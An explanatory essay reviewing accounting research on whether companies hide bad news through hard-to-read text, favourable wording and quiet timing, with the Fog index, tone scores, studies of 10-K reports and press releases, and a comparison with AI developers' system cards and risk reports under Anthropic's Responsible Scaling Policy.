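# Hiding bad news in plain sight: hard-to-read reports, favourable wording and quiet timing, in company reporting and AI safety disclosure

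## How a published fact can still go unnoticed

Corporate disclosure is the information a company publishes about itself, either by choice or because the law requires it. Shareholders use it to decide what the company is worth. If the company builds artificial intelligence, outside researchers and governments also use it to judge how dangerous its products are. Regulators have long known that publishing information does not ensure that readers understand it. *Annual Report Readability, Current Earnings, and Earnings Persistence* (Li, 2006) recounts that a study group at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises US stock markets, concluded in 1969 that the average investor could not readily follow a prospectus, the document a company issues when it sells shares. In 1998 the SEC adopted rules requiring plain English in prospectuses. Researchers in accounting, finance and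 environmental reporting have argued for decades about whether companies write obscurely on purpose.

In an invented example, a company that makes truck parts ends the year with a loss after two of its largest customers stop buying. The plainest way to report this is to write, "We lost money this year because two large customers left." A shareholder who reads that sentence knows what happened and can ask whether a third customer is about to leave.

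Suppose a company lost two large customers and made a loss that year. Its directors can publish this in ways that make readers less likely to ask about it. They can put it in a note on page 94 of a long report and write: "Operating performance during the period was adversely affected by the discontinuation of purchasing relationships with certain significant counterparties." They can use simple words but surround the fact with better news: "We made strong progress and improved our focus in a year when two large customers left and we lost money." Or they can state it plainly but post it on the company's website at six in the evening before a public holiday. They can also combine these methods.

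Accounting researchers class hard-to-read reports and favourable wording as impression management, the attempt to control readers' impressions. *Discretionary Disclosure Strategies in Corporate Narratives* (Merkl-Davies and Brennan, 2007), a review of the field, sorts such practices into seven strategies. Two obscure bad news, through hard-to-read text and persuasive language. Four emphasise good news, through favourable words and themes, layout and order, flattering comparisons with earlier years or rivals, and the choice of whichever profit figure looks best. The seventh concerns credit and blame, as when managers attribute a good year to their own decisions and a bad one to the weather or the economy. None of the seven covers timing. A later study, *Accounting narratives and impression management on social media*, treats the spreading of news as a separate strategy, and looks at companies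 that use hyperlinks and hashtags on Twitter to carry good earnings news further. A company that releases bad news quietly uses the same strategy to limit how far the news spreads.

### Omission and lying

A patient reader can still find the truck-parts company's bad news, however the company words or times it. But if the company reports its loss and omits the two customers, even a careful reader can't learn about them from the report, although a sharp one may wonder why last year's report discussed large customers and this year's does not. The company is lying if it writes that all its large customers renewed their contracts.

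The US SEC's Rule 10b-5, as Merkl-Davies and Brennan summarise it, prohibits untrue statements and the omission of material facts when leaving them out makes the rest misleading. A true but badly written sentence deep in a long report does not obviously violate either prohibition. Merkl-Davies and Brennan also describe the narrative parts of company reports as largely unregulated.

Selective disclosure means publishing or stressing favourable facts while leaving out or playing down unfavourable ones. It covers some omissions as well as the sentence about strong progress. Obfuscation is a narrower term for deliberately making a published fact harder to find or understand than it needs to be. Most of the argument is about whether the difficulty is deliberate, because researchers can measure how a sentence is written but have to infer why it was written that way.

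### Limited attention

In standard economic models of company reporting, readers take in everything, so none of these tactics would work and a fact would have the same effect in a footnote as in a headline. Hirshleifer and Teoh (2002), in *Limited Attention, Information Disclosure, and Financial Reporting*, instead assume that people can process only part of what is published at any time. Readers need attention both to notice a statement and to work out what follows from it, and prominent items draw attention away from dull ones. In their model, a fraction *f* of investors misses a given fact or its significance, while the remaining 1 − *f* takes it fully into account. The inattentive investors are otherwise quite rational, and it may even be sensible for them to skip the footnote, given what their time is worth. Suppose that attentive investors now value a share in the truck-parts company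 at $8, that everyone else still thinks it is worth $10, and that the two groups carry equal weight in the market. The price settles near $9. The attentive investors could in principle keep selling until the price reached $8, but Hirshleifer and Teoh assume that they dislike risk and stop before then.

Companies can also take advantage of readers who don't notice an omission. *Disclosure to a Credulous Audience* (Hirshleifer, Lim and Teoh, 2004) models observers who must divide their attention between what a company discloses and what they can infer from its silence. These observers end up too optimistic because some of them never ask why a company kept quiet. Noticing that a report lacks a note is harder than noticing the note on page 94.

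### Putting numbers on difficulty and tone

To study thousands of reports at once, researchers need scores that a computer can calculate. Readability is how easily the intended reader can take in a text, and the usual estimate in accounting research is the Fog index, which Robert Gunning, an American businessman with a background in newspaper and textbook publishing, devised in 1952:

Fog = 0.4 × (words per sentence + 100 × complex words / all words)

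A complex word has three or more syllables. The score is supposed to be the number of years of schooling a reader needs to understand the text on first reading, so a higher score means harder text.

The plain sentence about the two customers has 10 words, and one of them, "customers", is complex. That is 10%, so the score is 0.4 × (10 + 10) = 8. The page-94 version has 18 words, eight of them complex ("operating", "performance", "period", "adversely", "discontinuation", "relationships", "significant" and "counterparties"). That is 44.4%, so the score is 0.4 × (18 + 44.4), or about 25. By this measure, a reader needs eight years of schooling to understand the plain sentence and about 25 to understand the same news on page 94.

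"Affected" and "purchasing" also have three syllables but do not count, because they reach the third only through *-ed* and *-ing*. Gunning's rule excludes such verbs, proper nouns, familiar jargon and easy compounds like "newsletter", according to a University of North Carolina summary. Researchers do not always state these exceptions. Li defines a complex word as one with three or more syllables. By that definition, the page-94 sentence has ten complex words and scores about 29.

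Li also gives the usual labels for the scores. Text at 18 or above is "unreadable", 14 to 18 is difficult, 12 to 14 ideal, 10 to 12 acceptable and 8 to 10 "childish". Annual reports filed with the SEC between 1994 and 2004 averaged 19.4 in Li's sample, against 15.2 for editorials in the *Wall Street Journal*. The reports also averaged about 31,000 words. Li uses length as another measure of difficulty, reasoning that a longer document takes more effort to search.

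Tone is the balance of favourable and unfavourable wording. The simplest score needs two fixed lists of words, one positive and one negative:

Tone = (positive words − negative words) / all words

Suppose the positive list includes "strong", "progress" and "improved", and the negative list includes "lost" and "adversely". The plain sentence has one negative word in ten and scores −0.10. The sentence about strong progress has three positive words and one negative in twenty, so it scores (3 − 1) / 20 = +0.10. It still contains all the bad news and is still easy to read, with a Fog score of 10. The page-94 sentence is hard to read but not favourably worded, and its tone score is slightly negative, at −0.06. So a company can change one score a lot while barely changing the other, and neither score depends on when the report is published.

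### The documents

Most research on companies concerns the 10-K, the annual report that companies listed in the United States must file with the SEC. According to the SEC's investor page *Form 10-K*, it gives a comprehensive overview of the company's business and financial condition and includes audited financial statements. It differs from the "annual report to shareholders" that a company sends out before the meeting where shareholders elect directors, although researchers often call both annual reports.

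Much of a 10-K is prose. *Strategic complexity in disclosure* puts narrative at roughly 80% of the content of annual reports. Managers explain the past year and the outlook in Management's Discussion and Analysis, and the notes to the accounts give the detailed assumptions behind the figures. The median 10-K in Li's sample had about 23,000 words, including about 3,300 in the management discussion and 6,100 in the notes. Management is responsible for the text, but listed companies frequently pay outside agencies to draft the narrative sections, according to Merkl-Davies and Brennan. The intended readers are investors, who range from pension-fund analysts to people with a few hundred dollars in shares. Some critics of the plain-English rules have argued that companies should write mainly for the analysts.

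Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general AI models, publish system cards, which some call model cards. In these documents, they describe a model's abilities, safety tests and safeguards. They usually release a system card alongside the model, and its readers include customers, journalists, officials and outside safety researchers. Some of the contents are unwelcome news. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, acknowledged in the system cards for Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 that it was increasingly difficult to confidently rule out that its models had reached a threshold for automating AI research. It determined that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, and in February 2026 it published a separate report on the risk that the model might commit sabotage.

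Later that month Anthropic made such reports a regular part of its safety policy. A risk report gives a developer's overall judgement of the dangers its models pose, while a system card describes a particular model. This account relies on one developer's rules, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Under version 3.4, in force since July 2026, the company commits to publishing a risk report every three to six months, whether or not it has a new model to release. The report must cover all its publicly available models and certain models in internal use. It must present evidence about what they can do, describe the safeguards and the remaining risk, and explain why Anthropic thinks the benefits justify that risk. Staff experts draft the report, and the chief executive and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer approve it. Normally the board and a separate oversight trust then receive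 it. Anthropic removes some passages from the public version, but promises to disclose that each cut exists and to try to give a brief reason.

A 10-K contains accounts that an outside auditor has examined. Anthropic's policy requires outside review of a risk report in only two cases. The first is when the report covers models that can automate AI research to a specified degree and the public version omits too much for a reader to properly assess the conclusions. The second is when the trust asks for a review. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from the research organisation the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), calls the new reports valuable for transparency but adds that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

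### Two readings of a hard sentence

The directors may have wanted shareholders to skim past the note on page 94. Li found that companies with lower profits file reports that are harder to read, and suggested that managers may write this way to hide bad news. But the note may also be hard to read because the facts were difficult. Perhaps one customer had gone bankrupt still owing money, while the other had only suspended its orders under a contract with a cancellation fee, and the company's lawyers would not let anyone write that it had "left". An honest account would be long and full of words like "receivable" and "termination". Li's finding could have the same cause, since managers have less to explain after a simple, profitable year.

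Both schools have been at work for a long time, mostly without testing their assumptions against each other. When Merkl-Davies and Brennan surveyed the field in 2007, they could name only eight studies that had effectively distinguished impression management from useful extra information. (They also considered plain bad writing as an explanation, but thought it unlikely in documents that professionals draft.) Efretuei and Hussainey (2023), in *The Fog Index in Accounting Research*, reviewed 126 articles and found that the main challenge in using the index was still to separate obfuscation from the real complexity of a company's situation. According to Bushee, Gow and Taylor (2018), in *Linguistic Complexity in Firm Disclosures*, the distinction matters because complex language mixes obfuscation, which widens the gap between what different parties know about a company (information asymmetry),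 with informative technical detail, which narrows it.

The two sides disagree about three questions, and the most basic is what the scores measure. If a bad year produces long words and long sentences whatever managers intend, both sides would predict a link between losses and high Fog scores, so finding one doesn't show whether managers meant to hide the losses.

Deliberately unclear prose does little harm if analysts see through it and trade on what they find. Merkl-Davies and Brennan describe two schools of thought. One assumes that investors notice biased reporting and value the company lower because of it, which leaves managers no reason to try it. The other assumes that investors cannot correct for the bias, at least in the short term. Unlike syllable counts, experiments with readers and share price movements can help show whether investors are misled.

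A company may publish a statement on the evening before a holiday because its directors wanted few people to notice it, or because the auditors finished that afternoon and the filing deadline was midnight. To tell whether the timing was deliberate, a researcher has to know when the company could have published, as well as when it did.

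## The case that managers hide bad news in difficult text

Managers gain from writing a hard sentence only if it keeps the share price higher than a plain one would. In *The "incomplete revelation hypothesis" and financial reporting*, Bloomfield (2002) proposed that the harder a fact is to extract from public data, the less completely market prices reflect it, so managers could gain from difficult text. This differs from the efficient markets hypothesis, the standard theory of share prices, under which difficult text can't keep the price up because prices already reflect everything public.

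Finding information in a report mainly takes time and skill. Suppose an investor could make $3,000 by learning before others do that the truck-parts company has lost two large customers. If the news is on the first page of the annual report, learning it costs almost nothing. If an analyst has to spend four days comparing this year's notes with last year's, at $1,000 a day, the investor would lose $1,000 overall. A sensible investor doesn't look, and the price stays too high. Bloomfield's hypothesis comes from models in which all investors are rational and some facts are too expensive to dig out, so unlike Hirshleifer and Teoh's explanation, it doesn't require anyone to overlook anything.

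Bloomfield applied the idea to a dispute over whether companies should count employee stock options as an expense. Practitioners and regulators seemed unconvinced that prices reflected all public data, and their doubts were central to the dispute. If prices did reflect all of it, it would hardly matter whether companies deducted the cost from profit or disclosed it only in a note.

Managers can make a bad year harder to understand. According to Li, Bloomfield believes that managers make many decisions partly to keep investors from uncovering information that would move the share price. Li cites two earlier findings consistent with this view. Schrand and Walther found in 2000 that managers announcing results compare them with whichever past figure makes the improvement look largest. Riedl and Srinivasan found in 2005 that unusual gains and losses with their own line in the income statement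 were less likely to recur than those that appeared only in footnotes. Investors could therefore learn more about later years from the footnotes.

Li himself raised the objection that if a company loses $5 million, anyone who opens the accounts in its annual report will see the loss, however obscure the text. Hard text should be more useful for hiding something the accounts don't show, such as whether a good year is likely to be followed by another, so Li looked at future profits as well as current ones.

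### Profits and the Fog index

Researchers had been scoring the readability of annual reports for decades before Li, but with small samples. Only two of the 32 studies in a 1994 review by Jones and Shoemaker had samples of slightly more than 100, and the results on profitability conflicted. Li scored 55,719 annual reports with a computer program, after removing headings and tables because the Fog formula is meant for prose. The average report counted as unreadable, so Li was asking whether struggling companies wrote even harder ones.

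Companies also have innocent reasons to write hard reports, and Li tried to allow for them. Insurers and health-care companies had some of the highest Fog scores, while airlines and makers of stone, clay and glass products had some of the lowest. Li adjusted for industry, year, size, age, mergers, swings in profits and several other features, which together explained only about 8% of the differences in Fog scores. Much of the other 92% could reflect deliberate obfuscation by managers, though it could also reflect house style, lawyers' habits and errors in the measure.

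After these adjustments, the Fog scores of loss-making companies were 0.16 higher than those of profitable ones. That is equivalent to only four extra complex words in every thousand, or less than half a word more per sentence. When Li compared companies a quarter of the way up the profit ranking with companies three quarters of the way up, the difference was even smaller, about 0.05, in a sample where scores typically varied by 1.4. Adding profit to the model did not measurably improve its fit.

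The results for length are harder to dismiss. Loss-making companies' reports were about 20% longer, which adds roughly 4,700 words to search in a report of median length. Li measured length on a logarithmic scale, where the difference was 0.184, and he called it small too.

Li also compared each report with the same company's report from the year before, which removes any permanent difference between companies, such as a legal department that always writes badly. Reports from companies whose profits had fallen tended to become harder to read, by 0.09 Fog points relative to reports from companies whose profits had risen. The link between profit and Fog was more than three times as strong in the management discussion as in the report as a whole. The link between profit and length, however, was stronger in the notes to the accounts than in the management discussion.

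Li's result on future profits is larger. It concerns persistence, which is how much of a high profit this year carries over into later years. If persistence is 0.8, an extra $1 million of profit this year goes with an extra $800,000 next year. Li ranked the reports by Fog score and compared the scores a quarter of the way up (18.44) and three quarters of the way up (20.16). Among profitable companies, persistence was 0.05 lower at the harder level after one year and 0.07 lower after two. So for each extra $1 million of profit, the company with the harder report could expect to carry over about $50,000 less into the next year and $70,000 less into the year after.

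The one-year effect was as large as that of accruals, the part of profit that a company has recorded but not yet received or paid in cash. Accountants already treated large accruals as a warning that profits might not last. Li's result held when he compared each company only with itself over time, and when he excluded companies with unusual one-off gains or losses.

If managers write obscurely to hide bad prospects, then among loss-making companies, those whose losses will continue should write the reports that are hardest to read, because they have the most to hide. But Li found no link between the Fog index and how long losses lasted. This counts against the obfuscation view, because its prediction fails for the companies with the worst news. Defenders can reply that a large loss is too visible to hide, whereas a temporary profit looks just like a lasting one.

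Li checked in two further ways whether managers were behaving strategically. One was to look at executives' stock options, which are worth more when the share price is high. Executives with many unused options therefore have a stronger reason to delay the effect of disappointing news on the price. The link between hard text and short-lived profits was stronger at companies where executives held more of these options. Of Li's results, this one comes closest to testing the motive directly.

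Li based the other check on psychological research on lying. In experiments, liars use fewer words like "I", and fewer words like "but" and "except", than people telling the truth. Companies with low profits used more of both kinds, the opposite of what Li expected. Other word counts fitted his expectations better. Profitable companies that used more causal words, such as "because", or more future-tense verbs had profits that lasted less well. Li suggested that people may explain more when they are covering something up. He also warned that psychologists had mostly studied individuals outside business, whereas teams of managers and lawyers write annual reports.

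All of these results are correlations, and Li wrote that his research design could not prove what caused them. In his main calculations, he also assumed that any link between profits and readability that remained after the adjustments was strategic. Efretuei and Hussainey find that assumption throughout this kind of research, which starts from the idea that managers can shape the text and so obscure its meaning. Li put concealment forward only as a possibility, but the opening sentence of a University of Michigan press notice, *Firms with hard-to-read annual reports have lower earnings*, attributed to him the view that some reports are difficult because "they're hiding something".

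One trend in Li's data suggests that companies have some choice about how hard their reports are to read. The median Fog score fell soon after the SEC introduced its plain-English rules in 1998, mostly because management discussions became easier to read, while the notes contributed little. It's unlikely that business became simpler in just those years and in a way that affected mainly one part of the report. But after 2002 the scores rose above their earlier level, and Li wondered whether the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a US law that tightened the rules on company reporting that year, had something to do with it.

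British reports show a similar link between bad news and hard text. Efretuei (2020), in *Year and Industry-Level Accounting Narrative Analysis*, scored 4,226 firm-years of reports from 2000 to 2011. The companies were in the FTSE All-Share index, which covers about 98% of the UK stock market by value. Efretuei identified bad news using a list of 2,337 words that are negative in a financial context, instead of using profits. Reports with more negative wording had higher Fog scores, and the link grew stronger between 2006 and 2011. It tended to persist in five industries: basic materials, consumer services, finance, technology and utilities. Efretuei took this as support for obfuscation but noted Bloomfield's (2008) suggestion that managers discussing bad results have to give additional explanations. Negative words and long ones would be correlated under either account.

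### Companies that only just beat last year

To separate the two accounts, researchers need companies that have good news to report and something to hide. In *Earnings management and annual report readability*, Lo, Ramos and Rogo (2017) studied companies that had probably managed their earnings to beat the previous year's. Managing earnings means using the choices that accounting rules leave open, or changing the timing of real spending, to raise or lower reported profit, though some companies go further and break the rules.

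Suppose the truck-parts company made a profit of $10 million last year and is heading for $9.9 million this year. It sells on credit, so it has to estimate how many of its customers will never pay. The directors make a more hopeful estimate and set aside $200,000 less for unpaid bills. The company now reports a profit of $10.1 million, and the headline is that profits grew.

This company's profits rose a little, entirely because of a new estimate of unpaid bills. Li had found that higher profits go with easier text, so its management discussion should be easy to read if reports are hard only because bad news is hard to explain. But if managers write obscurely to hide things, the discussion should be hard to read, because shareholders would learn from a clear account where the increase came from. Lo and colleagues scored management discussions with the Fog index and found that the companies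 most likely to have managed their earnings in this way wrote harder ones.

This is better evidence of concealment than the link between losses and Fog scores, because both sides expect that link but expect different results for companies that have just beaten last year's profit. Li himself had noted that managers who had produced a good figure by manipulation might not want to make the report easy to read.

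Lo and colleagues could not directly observe what managers had done, so they studied companies that had probably managed their earnings, some of which may have edged past last year's figure honestly. Including honest companies would usually make a difference between the groups harder to detect, so it is not a good explanation for the result. A more serious problem is that a company that manages its earnings may also have complicated affairs, which are hard to describe whatever the managers intend. Because the result is a correlation, Lo and colleagues are right to conclude only that obfuscation contributes to making reports more complex, without claiming that it accounts for most of the complexity.

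A smaller French study is consistent with this. *Guiding through the Fog* (Ajina, Laouiti and Msolli, 2016) examined 163 companies on the French stock market between 2010 and 2013. It estimated earnings management from discretionary accruals, the accruals that a standard model cannot explain from the company's business. Companies with more estimated earnings management tended to have annual reports with higher Fog scores, meaning harder text, and the relation was statistically significant. But the study didn't single out companies with good news, so it is less useful for telling the two explanations apart.

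### Favourable wording in press releases

Managers who want to play down a weak outlook can also write about it cheerfully. Huang, Teoh and Zhang (2014), in *Tone Management*, looked for this in the press releases that companies issue with their annual results. These releases are voluntary, and companies have wide freedom over the wording. On average they contain more positive words than negative ones, whereas 10-Ks contain more negative ones. Investor relations staff told Huang and colleagues that they write the first draft from the finance department's figures, key messages from the chief executive and finance director, and guidance from lawyers, and that the chief executive approves the final version. The tone therefore probably reflects what the chief executive wants, which is harder to assume of a note deep in a 10-K.

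Cheerful wording is perfectly accurate when a company has had a good year, so Huang and colleagues needed to know how cheerful each release should have been. They collected 14,475 annual releases from 1997 to 2007 and scored them using lists of positive and negative words that Loughran and McDonald had drawn up for financial documents. (General-purpose lists count words like "tax" and "liability" as negative.) If a word like "not" came just before a positive word, they counted the positive word as negative. Next they estimated how tone normally varies with 13 facts available to investors at the time, including the company's profit, its size, its recent share returns and analysts' forecasts. This gave an expected tone for each release. The remainder is abnormal tone:

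Abnormal tone = actual tone − tone expected from the company's figures

Suppose a company with these figures would normally use four more positive words than negative ones per thousand, but its release has 11 more positive than negative. Its abnormal tone is the difference, seven words per thousand, which is about one standard deviation, a measure of how much the releases typically differ.

Companies with unusually cheerful releases went on to do worse. One standard deviation of extra cheerfulness went with later annual profits that were lower by 0.20% of the company's assets after one year, 0.27% after two and 0.41% after three, though the evidence for the two- and three-year effects was statistically weaker. The last figure is about 11% of the median company's profit. Cash flows were also lower in each of the three years. Managers might use abnormal tone honestly, to tell investors about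 good prospects that accounting rules don't let them record. Huang and colleagues argue that the results are enough to reject this explanation, since nobody would use cheerful words to signal that profits were about to fall.

Managers might still have been sincerely over-optimistic. To test whether they were acting strategically, Huang and colleagues looked at situations where a company has a particular reason to want a high share price, or has probably already manipulated its accounts. Each situation was more common when abnormal tone was higher.

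| Situation | Increase in odds for one standard deviation of extra favourable tone |
|---|---|
| Profit matches or just beats last year's | 9.2% |
| Profit matches or just beats analysts' forecasts | 7.3% |
| Company corrects its accounts for irregularities within two years | 11.3% |
| Company corrects its accounts for irregularities within three years | 9.8% |
| Company issues a large amount of new shares within a year | 9% |
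| Company makes a large acquisition within a year | 10% |

So companies that narrowly beat last year's profit, the kind Lo and colleagues studied, also tend to use unusually cheerful wording in their press releases. The corrections are also useful evidence because irregularities usually mean that the company manipulated its earnings, so they don't depend on anyone's estimate of which companies looked suspicious. However, the three-year group included only 460 corrections, and Huang and colleagues found no significant link for corrections within one year.

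Executives sometimes want a lower share price. A stock option lets its holder buy shares at a fixed price, often the market price on the day the option is granted, so a chief executive who is about to receive options gains if the share price is low that day. Releases were gloomier than expected around large grants. When tone was one standard deviation less favourable, the odds of a large grant were about 9% higher in the same year and 8% higher in the next. A naturally optimistic chief executive would write cheerfully whether they wanted a higher or a lower share price, so optimism can't explain the switch to a gloomier tone. But this result is less secure than the others, because Huang and colleagues did not have exact grant dates, and option grants were the only incentive without a significant link to tone when they considered all the incentives together.

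A weakness of the method is that the 13 facts used to set the expected tone explained only about 4% of the differences in tone between releases, so nearly all the variation counts as abnormal. Much of it must be chance or the habits of whoever wrote the draft. Habit can't be the main explanation, because a company's abnormal tone had little connection from one year to the next. Pure chance could explain that, but not the link between abnormal tone and lower profits three years later.

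Some results weakened when Huang and colleagues changed their method. The link with later profits was no longer statistically significant when they used a different list of financial words, although it remained significant with a modified general-purpose list. They also tried including managers' profit forecasts when estimating the expected tone. This cut the sample by about three quarters, and many results lost significance, though they stayed in the predicted direction.

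Other researchers had found that favourable wording comes before higher profits. Huang and colleagues attribute the difference from their own results partly to their separation of normal from abnormal tone. They found that normal tone was followed by higher profits the next year. Li similarly found that profitable companies that used more positive words had longer-lasting profits. So cheerful wording is often a fair description of a company that is doing well. The evidence for concealment comes from abnormal tone, which is wording more cheerful than the figures justify. Share prices rose when companies published releases worded this way and fell back over the following two quarters, which Huang and colleagues take as a sign that the wording temporarily misled investors.

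Managers can also choose which document carries the pessimistic wording. Huang and colleagues cite Davis and Tama-Sweet (2012), who compared press releases with the management discussions in companies' formal reports. When managers had strong incentives to report strategically, the management discussion was more pessimistic than the press release, and its pessimism was associated with poor profits later. Davis and Tama-Sweet suggested that managers put the pessimism in the management discussion because investors react less to it than to the press release.

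### Environmental reports

A shareholder who doubts a cheerful press release can compare it with audited accounts. Someone reading about a company's pollution usually has no audited figure that sums up the year as profit does, so the wording has more influence on what they conclude. The lack of such a figure also leaves managers freer to choose the wording.

Cho, Roberts and Patten (2010), in *The language of US corporate environmental disclosure*, expected companies with worse environmental records to write with more optimism and less certainty than companies with better ones. In an invented example, the truck-parts company might write, "We are proud of our progress and believe our sites may become cleaner over time." A company with a better record might write, "We released 40 tonnes of solvent last year and will close the paint line in March." The first statement is more cheerful but commits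 the company to almost nothing, and it has no figure or date that readers could check.

Cho and colleagues tested this on a sample of companies' environmental disclosures and found support for it. They concluded that companies use language and tone to manage what readers think of them, and that researchers should examine these as well as how much companies disclose and on what subjects. They compared different companies rather than following the same companies as their records changed, so this too is a correlation. Difficult facts could explain part of it. A company that has contaminated a river may not know what the clean-up will cost, and its lawyers will want cautious wording. But that uncertainty is no reason to sound more optimistic, so vagueness combined with optimism is better evidence of impression management than vagueness alone.

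Regulators seem able to change this kind of wording. In 2010 the SEC issued guidance on how companies should interpret its disclosure rules. *The Verbal Tone in Mandatory Environmental Disclosures* compares environmental passages in annual reports before and after the guidance, for companies in environmentally sensitive industries and in others. Word-counting software scored the later passages higher on "certainty" and "realism". As with the fall in Fog scores after the plain-English rules, this suggests companies could have written more definitely before. But a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other changes around 2010 as the cause, and firmer wording doesn't necessarily mean companies had become more honest about their pollution.

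*Strategic Environmental Deception* (2026) treats misleading environmental language as a deliberate response to a company's circumstances, and links pollution to wording that misleads without being false. Such wording is hard to detect and regulate, whereas false statements can bring legal consequences. The paper builds a continuous score for misleading wording, drawing partly on earlier studies of how executives speak on conference calls with investors. One of those studies, by Larcker and Zakolyukina, found that signs of deception in executives' answers predicted accounting manipulation better than a model based on discretionary accruals.

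Li found that the hardest text came from companies that were losing money. In the model in *Strategic Environmental Deception*, however, deceptive wording increases more steeply with pollution at financially stronger companies. If the model is right, a bad financial year that takes many words to explain can't be the reason for misleading environmental language.

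## The case that difficult text reflects difficult facts

A company usually has more to explain after a bad year than after a good one. Bloomfield (2008), in *Discussion of "Annual report readability, current earnings, and earnings persistence"*, considered this as one possible reason for Li's results. He also examined three years of one company's 10-Ks for things that might make a report long or hard to read.

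Losing two customers could add a lot of text to the truck-parts company's report. Suppose it has a production line that made parts only for them. Accountants have to test whether the line is still worth the amount recorded in the accounts. If it isn't, the company must write it down and explain how it arrived at the new value. Its lawyers worry that shareholders will sue if a third customer leaves and the report hadn't warned them of the risk, so they add a paragraph about dependence on large customers. The report is now several pages longer, although nobody wanted to hide anything.

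Some of the extra length of annual reports in bad years seems to come from particular events that companies have to account for. Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence (2017), in *The evolution of 10-K textual disclosure*, analysed 75,991 annual reports that 10,452 companies filed between 1996 and 2013, and estimated how many words each report spent on each of 150 topics. By their estimates, one-off losses equal to 10% of a company's assets were associated with about 17% more text on asset values and write-downs. After they allowed for one-off items, an overall loss made no clear difference to the amount of this text. Each serious weakness a company reported in its financial controls was associated with about 90% more text on controls.

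But other results in the same study are consistent with concealment. After adjustment for size, debt, age, industry and several other features, loss-making companies' reports were about 26% longer than other companies'. Their Fog scores were 0.16 higher, the same gap Li found. The reports were also vaguer, with about two fewer specific terms (names, places, dates and amounts) per thousand words, compared with an average of 52. An honest account of why two customers left should contain more specific terms than usual. Dyer and colleagues say the pattern is consistent with obfuscation.

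Part of the vagueness may have an innocent explanation. Loss-making companies wrote roughly 44% more about risks, and passages on risk typically contain only about 14 specific terms per thousand words because they describe things that have not happened yet. The adjustments behind the 26% and 0.16 gaps also did not account for write-downs, so we can't tell how much of either gap would remain among companies with equally complicated years.

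### Why annual reports doubled in length

Reports have become longer and harder to read at successful companies too. In Dyer and colleagues' data, the median 10-K grew from about 23,000 words in 1996 to almost 50,000 in 2013. The number of words in sentences repeated within the same report rose from 800 to nearly 3,300. Readability declined steadily after 2000. Hiding bad news could explain the whole trend only if managers had more and more of it to hide for over a decade.

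Increases in companies' size and complexity don't seem to explain the trends, which remained after adjustment for size, debt, number of business lines and similar features, and looked much the same in a fixed set of companies. Dyer and colleagues so looked at what the new text was about. They used latent Dirichlet allocation, a statistical method that finds "topics", or groups of words that tend to occur in the same documents, such as "debt", "loan" and "revolving". The method doesn't name the topics, so the researchers labelled each one after reading its words and some typical paragraphs. To choose the number of topics, they had assistants try to pick out a word that didn't belong, such as "inventory" in a list about borrowing. The assistants' choices matched the program's most often when it used 150 topics.

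Three topics grew far more than the rest, and each had been the subject of a new rule.

| Topic | Extra words in the median report, 1996–97 to 2012–13 | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| Fair value (an estimate of what an asset would sell for now) and write-downs | 4,317 | Accounting standard SFAS 157, compulsory for financial years beginning after mid-November 2007 |
| Internal controls (a company's checks on its own accounts) | 2,216 | Sarbanes-Oxley Act, with certification from 2004 and 2005 |
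| Risk factors (events that could harm the company) | 2,093 | SEC requirement for a separate section of the 10-K, from 2005 |

The next topic, customer accounts, grew by fewer than 600 words. Dyer and colleagues' conclusion that the three topics account for virtually all of the increase in length seems too strong, because their growth adds up to about 8,600 words, while the median report grew by roughly 27,000. The real share could be well above or below the one third that these figures imply, since the medians for separate topics need not sum to the median for the whole report. A topic that fewer than half of companies mention, for example, has a median of zero however much those companies write about it. In a published response, *Discussion of "The evolution of 10-K textual disclosure"*, Miller (2017) accepted that new reporting rules drove the trend but advised caution about any single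 finding because the study takes such a high-level view.

The evidence that the rules caused the growth in these three topics is much better. Text on each topic jumped in the years when its rule took effect. Text on internal controls also shrank when the requirements eased, from a peak of about 3,900 words in 2006 to about 2,100 after a new auditing standard allowed auditors to combine two separate reports. Managers' wish to hide things is unlikely to have peaked in the same year. Dyer and colleagues also examined 16,038 annual reports from companies outside the United States that were not subject to the SEC's requirements on controls and risk, and found almost nothing on either topic, before or after the American rules. Text on fair value did grow in these reports, at about the time that an international standard introduced similar requirements.

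The rules also help explain the rise in Fog scores. Passages on internal controls had a median score of 26.6, compared with 20.8 for text that did not fall under compliance with accounting and SEC requirements. About 87% of the words in the controls passages were in sentences containing a stock phrase that at least three quarters of companies used that year. Li had wondered whether the Sarbanes-Oxley Act caused the rise in scores after 2002, and these results suggest it was a large part of the reason.

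Companies still had some choice about how to comply. Dyer and colleagues compared the fifth of companies with the most volatile share prices to the fifth with the least volatile. The risky companies had already written a lot about risk before 2005. The safe ones added more when the SEC made risk disclosure compulsory, and their text was more repetitive and harder to read. This pattern doesn't fit concealment, because the companies with the least to hide wrote the more obscure warnings. Perhaps their lawyers copied standard wording as a precaution. Readers are still worse off, because a warning that matters now sits among thousands of words that could appear in almost any report.

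New rules can explain why everyone's reports became longer, but not why some are harder to read than others filed in the same year. Li adjusted for the year, so a rule that added 4,000 words to every report would not produce the difference between profitable and loss-making companies. A rule could produce that difference only if it required more text from companies in trouble, as the rules on write-downs do.

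### Managers who polish good news

Real reports are hard to compare because the same manager never writes up both a good and a bad version of the same year, but an experiment can avoid this problem. *Firm performance, reporting goals, and language choices in narrative disclosures* (Asay, Libby and Rennekamp, 2018) studied how experienced managers' wording varied with whether performance was good or poor and with how strongly they wanted to present themselves well. Reports of bad news were harder to read than reports of good news, but only among managers with a stronger motive to look good. The difference came mainly from managers trying to make good news easier to read, not from deliberate attempts to obscure bad news.

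In an invented example, managers with nothing at stake write reports with a Fog score of 18, whether the year was good or bad. One manager with a reason to look good leaves good news at 18 but makes bad news harder to read, at 20. Another leaves bad news at 18 but makes good news easier to read, at 16. In both cases bad news scores two points higher than good news, so a researcher with only the finished reports can't tell the two managers apart. Asay and colleagues could compare managers with stronger and weaker motives, and they found behaviour closer to the second manager's.

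This result counts against the idea that managers obscure bad news on purpose. It also counts against the idea that bad news is hard to write about clearly whatever the writer's motive, because managers with a weaker motive should then have produced the gap too, and they didn't. Defenders of the second idea can reply that an experiment leaves out much of what makes a real bad year hard to describe, such as a write-down that takes a page to explain or a lawyer who insists on extra wording.

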